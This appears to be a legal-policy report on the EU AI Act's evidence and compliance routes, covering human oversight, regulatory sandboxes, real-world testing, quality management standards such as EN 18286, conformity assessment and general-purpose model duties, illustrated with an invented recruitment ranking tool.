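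A good trial result may not last. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automated systems wears down the skills that oversight requires. A recruiter who has judged applications unaided for ten years may do well in the trial but less well after two years of reading ranked lists. Employers would have to repeat the trial periodically to detect any decline.

### Green's critique and the replies

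Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the best-known case against relying on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they assign people a task that, according to the research, people cannot reliably perform. He concluded that such rules can also do harm. They make a flawed system seem safe, so an agency may adopt software it would otherwise have had to reject, and they shift the blame for errors from the agency and the vendor to the employee who oversees the system.

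Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify why the algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification. In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly concluded that people should monitor AI only where there is proof that doing so prevents harm in the case at hand.

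*Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) identifies two claims in the literature in defense of oversight. Oversight can help correct bias and error, and it creates accountability by making particular people responsible. The first claim depends on the setting, and the Joint Research Centre's results are evidence against it in hiring. Accountability is valuable even if overseers miss many errors, because a rejected applicant can ask a person to explain and reconsider the decision. But if the recruiter had no realistic chance of noticing the error, holding them responsible shifts blame in the way Green describes.

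The Act answers part of Green's objection. Article 14 applies alongside the requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and a provider cannot use human oversight to excuse a failure to meet them. His point about false reassurance is harder to answer, because the Act requires an assessment of the oversight measures without stating how well overseers must perform. The company could file the table above, with its 18% catch rate, or a paragraph stating that trained recruiters review every list. Since the company assesses its own compliance, nobody outside it would have to judge whether either document was adequate before the tool went on sale.

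## Sandboxes and trials in real conditions

The trial with planted errors used old applications, so nobody's job depended on the outcome. A provider can also test its system on real cases before release. The company could let a few employers rank real applicants with its tool, then observe what recruiters do with the list in an ordinary working week.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research and testing before release from the Act, but not tests in real-world conditions. A provider can run those tests in a regulatory sandbox, which is a programme supervised by an authority, or outside one under Article 60.

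### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority lets providers develop and test innovative AI systems under its supervision for a limited time. The provider and the authority first agree on a plan that sets out the objectives, methods, conditions and timetable. The authority then advises the provider on how to comply with the Act. If a test creates a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce, the authority can suspend the test.

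Sandboxes in other fields sometimes exempt companies from legal requirements. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed common principles for sandboxes in general, and The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) mentions temporary exemptions as one possibility. Article 57 of the AI Act instead bars authorities from fining a participant that infringes the Act, provided the participant keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The participant must still compensate anyone it harms.

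Article 59 also lets sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, transport safety or public services. A commercial recruitment tool would be unlikely to qualify, but one for a state employment service might.

The Commission's detailed rules, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, appeared on 11 November 2026. According to the recitals reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), small firms have priority and pay nothing unless exceptional costs arise, while authorities may charge other participants the actual cost. When choosing between applicants, authorities consider the system's novelty, the legal questions it raises and its benefit to the public. The company might not be admitted, since software that ranks CVs is no longer new. Its best argument would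 be a new safeguard, because the recitals also count novel compliance measures as innovation.

### Real-world testing under Article 60

Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that Article 60 exists because sandbox testing can be complex and difficult for providers. Article 60 allows providers to test a high-risk system in real use, alone or with future deployers, if they meet certain conditions. The table lists the main conditions and illustrates them with an invented trial of the ranking tool.

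| Condition | Rule | Trial of the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The market surveillance authority approves the test and its plan. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law does not allow tacit approval | Plan for 60 vacancies at five employers, submitted in March 2027 |
| Registration | The provider registers the test in an EU database under a unique number | Only authorities can read the entry, unless the company agrees to make it public |
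| Consent | Subjects give informed consent beforehand and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason | Applicants who refuse go through the employer's usual procedure |
| Duration | No longer than necessary and at most six months. The provider can extend this by up to six months if it explains the need to the authority beforehand | May to October 2027 |
| Reversibility | People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's output | No rejections go out until a second recruiter has read the bottom half of the list |
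| Oversight | Qualified people at the provider and the deployers oversee the test | A trained recruiter at each employer can stop it |

The police may test a system without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm those people, and their data must be deleted afterwards. Tests in law enforcement and migration are recorded in a non-public section of the database.

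Consent must be freely given, which is difficult in recruitment because an applicant who wants the job may be afraid to refuse. Article 61 requires the provider to explain the purpose and length of the test, the right to refuse, and how to ask for a reversal of the system's output. The provider must date and document each consent and give the applicant a copy.

Whether a system's output can be reversed depends on timing. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom the tool ranked 310th while the vacancy is open, but can do little once someone else has signed the contract. The second reading in the example therefore has to come before any rejection.

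Because the authority's silence can count as approval, a plan may be approved without anyone there having read it. This makes approval weaker evidence, so the company should keep any reply it receives, and an inspector should ask whether there was one.

A test that meets all the conditions does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. From 2 December 2027, this will let a provider test an Annex III system on real people without first completing a conformity assessment. Before that date, the company could lawfully sell its tool without one, so it needs the exemption less. It also could not use such a test to claim the exception for systems already on the market, because the test would not legally count as releasing the tool.

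### The records and their legal weight

Both routes produce documents that the company can add to its technical file.

| Record | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox plan | Provider and authority | Objectives, methods and conditions agreed in advance |
| Real-world testing plan | Provider | Who takes part, where, for how long, and how the provider monitors the test |
| Incident report | Provider | Any serious incident and the response to it |
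| Notice of final outcomes (Article 60) | Provider | Results, or the fact that the provider suspended or ended the test |
| Written proof (sandbox) | Authority, if the provider asks | Activities the provider completed successfully |
| Exit report (sandbox) | Authority | Activities, results and lessons |

Under Article 60, the provider must report serious incidents to the authority. It must also reduce the risk immediately or, failing that, suspend or end the test. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the tool led an employer to reject applicants because of their ethnic origin, the provider might have to report it, even though nobody was physically hurt.

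Under Article 57(7), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, providers may use the written proof and the exit report to demonstrate compliance. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take both documents "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". Tests outside a sandbox produce neither document, so the weight of their results depends only on their quality.

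Leaving a sandbox does not approve a system for release or create a presumption of conformity, according to the new implementing regulation's recitals on Europalov. This rules out the kind of seal of approval that Legal AIR's *Spain legislates the EU's first AI Act regulatory sandbox* suggested participants could obtain. A notified body could accept the exit report as evidence instead of repeating a test, but it still has to reach its own conclusion.

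The promise of faster assessment means little for the ranking tool, because no notified body assesses it. The exit report could help later if an inspector questioned the tool, because the company could use it to show that another authority had observed the testing.

The exit report is also more informative than the written proof, which covers only what went well. An exit report may describe failures, and Legal AIR lists a negative report among the risks of taking part in a sandbox. An inspector who finds only the written proof in a file should ask for the exit report. Outsiders may never see it, because it can be published only if both the provider and the authority explicitly agree.

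### The 2026 changes

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, gave member states another year to set up their sandboxes. Each must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other countries. The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox, but only for the systems it supervises, which do not include the ranking tool.

The new deadline leaves the company little time to use a sandbox before its planned release. The European Commission's *Article 58* gives authorities three months to decide on an application. If the company applied on 2 August 2027, it might get a decision in early November, about two months before the release. Unless its country opens a sandbox early, a test under Article 60 is the more realistic choice.

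The Omnibus also extended Article 60 beyond Annex III, to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Other laws on testing these products still apply, so a company that tests an AI-guided surgical robot under Article 60 must also follow the rules on clinical trials.

The new Article 60a lets member states decide whether to allow real-world tests for the products in Section B, which include cars, aircraft and now machinery. A state that wants to allow them must adopt a framework and notify the Commission first. The framework must require an agreed testing plan and most of the safeguards in Article 60, including consent, time limits and qualified oversight.

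That list omits Article 60's requirements that the test be registered in the EU database and that the system's output be reversible. Leaving out reversibility is understandable, since nobody can undo a self-driving car's braking after it has braked, and a strict rule could have prevented road tests altogether. The reason for omitting registration is less obvious. It is also unclear whose consent a road test needs, because the Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test. This plainly covers a passenger but may not cover a pedestrian crossing in front of the car.

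Manufacturers of Section B products may be able to test outside a sandbox sooner than inside one. The implementing regulation allows real-world tests of these products in a sandbox only once their sector's law contains the AI Act's requirements, a condition that Article 60a does not impose. Work on the national frameworks has begun. Uuk reports that on 18 November 2026 the Commission briefed member states on the frameworks for autonomous vehicles.

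### The Spanish pilot

Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox from April 2025 to June 2026. Its digital ministry accepted applications for a month from 23 December 2024, as it announced in *The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call* (2024). The ministry's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) reports 44 applications, with 18 small or medium-sized firms and six start-ups among the applicants. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, put the number of systems in the programme at twelve, all high-risk. Eleven completed it, and the ministry gave no reason for the difference in its announcement.

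Participants began with training and advice on their legal duties. They then analysed and adapted their systems, and compliance was verified in the final phase. The main published product is a set of technical guides that AESIA now offers to all providers.

The closing announcement omits results for individual systems, which requirements participants found hard, how many systems needed changes and how strict the verification was. The programme took about fourteen months, with experts supporting the companies throughout, which suggests that compliance was a lot of work. But some of that time went into improving the guides, so the total is a poor estimate of how long a single company would need.

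The pilot also provides little evidence about real use. AESIA describes the sandbox as an environment for testing systems under real conditions before launch, but it reports only that the twelve systems received training and consulting. None of the three phases the ministry describes was a trial with real users.

A bill that the Spanish government approved on 26 May 2026 would allow supervisory authorities to open more sandboxes for their own sectors and require the authorities that protect fundamental rights to take part.

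### Other sandboxes and the EU testing facilities

Most other countries started later. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, who found that only Spain's sandbox was operating. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans.

In its report on a pilot project, ZEVEDI (2026), a German research centre for digitalisation, distinguishes three types of sandbox: those that mainly help authorities learn, those that promote innovation and those that test products. The centre considers it an open question which of these functions will characterise sandboxes under the AI Act. The answer affects the value of an exit report, since one from an advisory programme may contain no measurements.

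A provider can use its sandbox exit report in any member state. Article 58 requires participation in a sandbox to have the same legal effects throughout the Union, so a report from a lenient authority formally counts as much as one from a strict authority. The implementing regulation sets common criteria and templates to limit differences in strictness between authorities.

The EU and its member states also fund four networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for manufacturing, health care, farming and smart cities. None specialises in recruitment software. The networks offer companies realistic places to test, such as a pilot production line or a working farm. Article 58 requires sandboxes to direct participants to these facilities where relevant. The facilities are not authorities, so their test reports do not have the status of an exit report, but a provider can include them in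 its technical file.

### What trials add to laboratory tests

A trial with employers can reveal problems that the company did not think to test. The company might use complete job advertisements in its laboratory tests, while one of the five employers writes two-line advertisements and gets nearly random rankings. Another employer's software might cut off every CV after the second page before the tool receives it. The company would also learn how far down the list recruiters read when they have other work to do, and could check its assumption that few of them look at the bottom half.

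Accuracy is harder to measure in a real-world trial than in the laboratory, because real applications come without correct answers. Employers usually don't learn how well even the people they hire perform until after the trial. In the invented trial, the second recruiter's reading substitutes for the correct answers. If that recruiter finds 40 suitable people in the bottom half whom the first recruiter passed over, the company can count them as probable errors, although the count rests on one person's opinion.

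The trial may also include too few people from the groups that matter most, and rare failures may not occur during it at all. Sixty vacancies could attract 12,000 applicants, but if only two of the vacancies are for nurses, the company will learn little about how the tool treats foreign nursing diplomas.

Relying on volunteers can also distort the results. Suppose 500 qualified people apply and 400 agree to take part. The tool wrongly places 32 of the 400, or 8%, in the bottom half. The 100 who refuse include a higher proportion of people with unusual careers, who expect software to misjudge them, and the tool would have wrongly placed 25 of the 100 in the bottom half. The true error rate is then 57 in 500, or 11.4%, which is above the company's limit of 10%, but the measured rate is 8%. The company cannot test the people who refused, but it can record how many there were and, where data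 protection law allows, compare their occupations with those of the volunteers. The employers are volunteers too, and those with careful recruiters may be the most willing to join.

Supervision makes a trial safer but less realistic. Claudio Novelli and colleagues, cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service, treat the level of realism as one of the choices an authority must balance when it designs a sandbox. In the ranking trial, a second reader protects applicants, but employers who buy the tool in 2028 probably won't have one. The second reading may change how the first recruiter works. Some recruiters will read more carefully because a colleague will see what they missed, and others will skip the bottom half because someone else will read it.

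## Quality management, standards and conformity assessment

A test or trial shows how one version of a system behaved. Providers revise their systems constantly, so an inspector may also want to know whether the provider would have noticed if a new version was worse than an earlier one. The Act therefore requires evidence about how the provider works. The provider must run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for building, testing and changing its AI systems, and must complete a conformity assessment before release.

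### The quality management system

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to document their quality management system in written policies, procedures and instructions. It lists 13 aspects that the system must cover. The table groups these aspects and gives an invented record for each group.

| Aspects in Article 17(1) | Record for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Strategy for compliance, including assessments and later changes | Decision of March 2027 on which retraining counts as a planned change |
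| Design, quality control and testing | Minutes of the review that removed employment dates from the score |
| Technical specifications, including standards | List of the standards applied, with an alternative for each gap |
| Data management | Log of who collected, labelled and deleted each set of applications |
| Risk management, monitoring after release, incident reports | Monthly figures from employers, with the name of the person who read them |
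| Communication with authorities, customers and others | Employers' complaints and the replies |
| Record-keeping and resources, including security of supply | The model supplier's notice that it will withdraw a version, and the plan to replace it |
| Responsibilities of managers and staff | Chart naming the person who can stop a release |

The procedures alone are weak evidence, because a company can buy them from a consultant. The records show whether staff followed the procedures. An inspector could pick one change, such as a switch to a new version of the language model in June 2028, and ask for the change request, the repeated tests, the signed report and the approval. If the approval is older than the tests, the company did not follow its own procedure.

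Even perfect records cannot show that the tool ranks people well, because a company could follow every procedure and still choose a threshold at which the tool wrongly rejects a quarter of qualified nurses.

The amended Article 17 lets all providers scale their quality management systems to the size of their organisation, provided they keep the rigour and protection the Act requires. The Omnibus also extended the option to simplify some elements of the system from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized firms. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, a firm loses this option if it has partner or linked enterprises. An independent software company with 60 employees could use the simplified version, but one majority-owned by a large group could not. The Commission must issue guidelines on which elements firms may simplify, but the article sets no deadline.

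Some companies, such as makers of medical devices, already run a quality management system under other laws and can add the AI procedures to it. Banks satisfy most of Article 17 by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, but they still need the Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring and incident reports.

### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

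A provider may design its own procedures or follow a harmonised standard, which European standards organisations develop at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and Commission officials observe without a vote. The Commission then reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

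That publication requires authorities to presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption is rebuttable, so an inspector with contrary evidence can still find a breach. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not follow them must demonstrate compliance another way.

The European Commission described its checklist for reviewing standards in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the checklist, tests in a standard should be reproducible, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. The last criterion fits Article 17 badly because a quality management system consists largely of requirements on the company.

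The presumption of conformity extends only to the provisions that a standard covers. In its standardisation request, the European Commission describes this as a presumption that the system meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 "covered by those standards or parts thereof". That range excludes Article 17, which covers quality management. Article 40(1) of the Act likewise ties the presumption for high-risk systems to Section 2 of the chapter, which ends at Article 15, while Article 17 is in Section 3. On a literal reading, a standard on quality management would create no presumption of conformity.

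The Commission evidently reads the Act differently, because its request also asked for a standard on Article 17. The Omnibus supports that reading by adding to Article 40(2) a reference to a presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations in both sections. Inspectors will probably accept the broader reading, but Article 40(1) still has its old wording.

A standard may also regulate a process without guaranteeing its result. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, said that a system whose provider followed the prescribed processes can carry the CE mark and still be biased or discriminatory (Euronews, 2025).

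### EN 18286

The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The Commission referenced the standard on 14 October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the same service's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for providers in any sector.

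CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft sent to national bodies for comment, defines quality as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. Its clauses cover a system's initial design, testing, supply chain, changes and incidents. An optional annex describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights. For example, a company that makes a ranking tool might follow the annex to consult a nurses' association and a disability group before deciding which of the tool's risks are acceptable.

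Annex ZA lists the legal provisions that the standard covers. In the final version, these are reportedly Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up the technical file before release and keep it up to date. If so, following the standard would create no presumption of conformity for the file's contents or the tool's accuracy.

The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write the standard, expects it to bring stronger safeguards against unfair AI. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC also mentions measures on human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. These measures are part of a system of procedures, so a company that follows them will have a method for managing its data, but it must still prove that its test applicants resemble real ones.

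### The unfinished standards

The other standards cover most of what matters to a rejected applicant, but according to the European Parliament, they were all still drafts in October 2026.

| Subject | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, with a Slovenian edition dated July 2026 |
| Logging; originally also human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, with a Slovenian edition dated July 2026 |
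| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The Slovenian edition of the draft quality management standard was dated 1 January 2026, and the Official Journal cited the finished standard nine and a half months later. If the cybersecurity and logging standards take as long, counting from the dates of the Slovenian editions in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the Journal could cite them around April 2027. That would be early enough for the December deadline but late for a company that settles its test plan in the spring.

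Standards on bias or accuracy may take longer, because experts have to agree on what to measure. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The measures let them publish a standard directly after a successful first vote, without the usual final vote. This saves months but gives critics one fewer chance to object.

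If the standards fail, the Commission can write "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance can help a provider, but it does not create that presumption.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Many AI companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable for Article 17, finding "foundational differences" in the meaning of "risk" and in the purpose of the management system.

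ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO approach, a company whose AI system screens applicants might record "lawsuit over discrimination" as a risk and respond by buying insurance. The applicants would be no better off, and Article 9 would still require the company to reduce the discrimination itself.

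The certificate also concerns an organisation's management, so it is weak evidence about any particular product. The work behind it is still useful. The draft of EN 18286 contains tables that match its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. A certified company can use these tables to find which procedures it can keep and which it has to add.

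### The dispute over who writes the standards

Since harmonised standards have legal effects, critics want to know who drafts them. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21, along with minutes and working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

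The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that personal data protection and copyright prevented wide publication of membership lists and minutes. Anyone interested could apply to take part through their national standards body. The Commission's later reply to the Ombudsman showed that the lists would reveal little anyway, because the committee's platform names only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer.

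Corporate Europe Observatory found that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of those working on AI in the national standards bodies of France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. But the Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire indicating that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together form more than half of JTC 21.

Both findings could be true, because they describe different groups. The questionnaire is weaker evidence of independence than it may seem, since a consultant could answer as "independent" while working for an undisclosed client. The national figures show who attended, but not whose proposals ended up in the text. The Commission argues that the work requires industry expertise, and that small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions are also represented. The small firms' organisation leads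 the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In April 2026 she requested a meeting to find out whether the Commission could legally require the standards organisations to be more open (Anjinho, 2026). In her decision of 25 November, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards and is working to involve civil society.

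*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced on 27 November that the Ombudsman had encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations for more transparency. She also made a series of suggestions, which do not bind the Commission.

In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that the ruling covers a standard once the Official Journal has cited it. On that reasoning, the company should be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission, but not the draft on bias.

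### Internal control under Annex VI

The company behind the ranking tool carries out internal control alone, in three steps.

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical file to decide whether the tool meets Articles 8 to 15.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the tool, and the way it will monitor it after release, match the file.

The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity. It identifies the system and the provider, states that it is issued under the provider's sole responsibility, and lists the harmonised standards applied. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with data protection law. The signatory gives their name and function, and the date.

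The company also adds the CE mark, which can be digital for a software-only tool if users can find it easily. Before release, the company registers itself and the tool in the EU database for high-risk systems.

Annex VI does not require a separate report on the provider's internal conformity checks. A company could spend three weeks on them or one afternoon, and the declaration of conformity would look the same. A careful provider would record who did the checks, which documents they read, what they found and what the company corrected.

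Published guides can help organise the work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) presents the requirements as questions, such as whether the provider has a risk management system and has drawn up the technical documentation. An inspector can verify a specific answer, such as "Yes, see risk 14, retested on 9 June, 66% for nursing posts".

An authority can temporarily allow a system onto the market before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. A recruitment tool is unlikely ever to qualify. The provider of a system that does qualify must still finish the assessment.

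### The notified body under Annex VII

Of the Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need a notified body, and their providers can choose internal control instead only if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications. So far the Official Journal has cited only a standard on quality management, so these providers cannot currently choose internal control. If the rules applied today, a provider of a camera system for identifying banned fans in a stadium would need a notified body.

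The provider normally chooses the notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure, in which the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and, separately, the technical file of each AI system. The provider submits both and declares that it has not applied to another body for the same assessment, which makes it harder to try several bodies in search of a lenient one. The notified body has considerable powers during the examination.

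| Subject | What the notified body may do |
|---|---|
| Data | Obtain full access to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and necessary, including by remote connection |
| Tests | Demand more evidence or further tests, and run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it |
| Model | Obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient |
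| Quality management | Carry out periodic audits after approval, and assess planned changes to the system |

If the camera system passes, the body issues a certificate valid for at most four years, which it can renew after another assessment. If the system fails, the body must give reasons. If the fault is in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

A notified body may have difficulty getting access to a closed model that the provider licenses, because the provider does not have the parameters and the supplier would have to cooperate. Giving the body access to data may also conflict with Article 4a, which bans sharing the sensitive data used in bias tests with other parties. The Act does not specify whether a notified body counts as another party, so the provider should settle this with the body before collecting the data.

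The draft standard on conformity assessment could make assessments more uniform. According to the German technical association VDE, the standard will set out assessment phases, the types of evidence for each requirement and the responsibilities of both sides.

### Regulated products and the AI Office

For AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, the assessment under the product's own law must also cover the AI Act's requirements. One assessor can therefore examine an AI-guided surgical robot both as a medical device and as an AI system. The Omnibus added the quality management system and later audits to this assessment. If a system falls under both a product law and Annex III, the product procedure takes precedence.

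Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. The amended Article 43(3) keeps this option for products with AI, but only for manufacturers that also apply standards or common specifications covering all the requirements for high-risk AI. The standards are delayed, and without a full set by August 2028, a manufacturer that could otherwise have assessed its own product would need a notified body.

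Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for outside assessments of the systems it supervises. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and which the provider pays directly. The rule will affect few systems, because most systems the Office supervises need no outside assessment. One affected system would be an emotion recognition system built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model.

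Notified bodies need a designation under the AI Act for the types of system they assess. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes for these types. A body might hold one code for emotion recognition and another for systems that process images and video. The list has a code for AI that no other code covers, including AI agents, but has no code for recruitment.

It is unclear whether any body had obtained a designation by early December 2026. The Act's chapter on notified bodies has applied since August 2025, but the codes have existed only since 27 July 2026, and member states have been slow to set up assessment arrangements. As a stopgap, bodies already designated under the product laws may assess AI in those products if authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Biometric systems have no such stopgap,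 and their rules take effect eight months before those for products.

### What compliance costs

The most widely quoted official cost estimates come from the impact assessment the Commission published with its proposal in 2021. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4% of the system's value, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission based these figures on a study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank.

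The same study estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The set-up alone would cost more than the average AI system is worth. Opponents of the Act tend to quote the set-up cost and supporters the lower figure, but the two figures measure different things. A company needs only one quality management system for all its products, and many already have one.

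All these figures are forecasts based on estimated hours and wages. They predate the final text of the Act and the spread of products built on licensed language models. Quality management will probably be the largest expense for a small company with a single product, unless the Commission's guidelines allow the company to simplify a great deal.

### Providers that assess themselves

The obvious objection to internal control is that the company assesses its own product. It chooses the metrics, sets the thresholds, runs the tests, reviews the technical documentation and signs the declaration of conformity, and it loses money if it finds a reason to delay release. Even an honest team may overlook faults in a product it has spent two years building.

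Defenders reply that the provider signs the declaration under its sole responsibility and risks a fine if it is wrong. Compensation claims are a weaker deterrent in recruitment. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software released after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination. A rejected nurse would first have to suspect that the tool had ranked her unfairly, and would then have to rely on equality law, probably against the employer.

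Authorities can inspect the tool later, but inspection deters violations only if it is likely enough, and it happens after the tool has already ranked people.

The most practical argument for letting providers assess their own AI systems is the shortage of outside assessors, and medical devices show how serious such a shortage can become. In 2017 the EU tightened its rules for these devices and required outside assessment of many more of them. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies, the organisations that carry out the assessments, had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU extended the deadlines in 2023 because notified bodies lacked capacity and many manufacturers were not ready.

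That experience supports both sides. It suggests that requiring outside assessment of every recruitment tool in 2027 would have caused a long queue. But most of these manufacturers had dealt with product regulators for years, and notified bodies still cite incomplete applications as a reason for refusal. First-time providers of AI systems are unlikely to write better files, and under internal control no notified body will return incomplete ones.

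Outside assessors also have a conflict of interest, since the provider pays them. But they can demand data and refuse a certificate, which a company's own staff may find hard to do. The company behind the ranking tool could voluntarily hire an independent reviewer and keep the full report, including the criticisms. The review would not create a presumption of conformity, but it would give an inspector a second opinion written before the release.

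The Act treats the current division between internal control and outside assessment as provisional. Recital 125 justifies limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers have little experience with the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure to recruitment and the other areas in points 2 to 8 of that annex. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether enough notified bodies are available.

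## Evidence about general-purpose models

The ranking tool runs on a language model another firm developed. That firm does not need a conformity assessment for the model, because the procedure applies only to high-risk systems. Chapter V of the Act sets out the firm's duties, with one set for all general-purpose models and a stricter set for those with systemic risk.

### Documentation for every model

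Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results. The AI Office and national authorities can request it. Section 1 of Annex XI lists the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence and acceptable use policy. The provider must also describe its training methods and main design choices, the origin of its data, its checks for biased data, and the computing power and energy it used.

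Firms that build the model into their own systems receive a separate set of documents, which should help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. But Annex XII, which lists the minimum contents, does not mention evaluation results, so the model firm could cover every item without giving the company behind the ranking tool any test results. That company could invoke the general duty to explain limitations, although Article 53 also protects the model firm's trade secrets.

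Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, need to meet only these two requirements. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### Evaluation of models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous.

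Section 2 of Annex XI requires the provider to add to the model's documentation a description of its evaluation criteria, metrics and results, and of how it looked for the model's limitations. Where applicable, the provider must also describe how its staff or outsiders carried out adversarial testing, and how it adapted the model, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

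The Act does not specify which dangers to test for, how long to keep testing, or what result would make a model too dangerous to release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models fills some of these gaps.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code, which appeared on 10 July 2025. According to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security concerns only models with systemic risk. Sidley, another law firm, notes that the transparency chapter comes with a form for recording providers' documentation.

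Signing the Code is optional. Providers may show compliance by other appropriate means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards can do that. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models. A signatory therefore has a recognised way to argue that it meets Article 55, but must still convince the AI Office.

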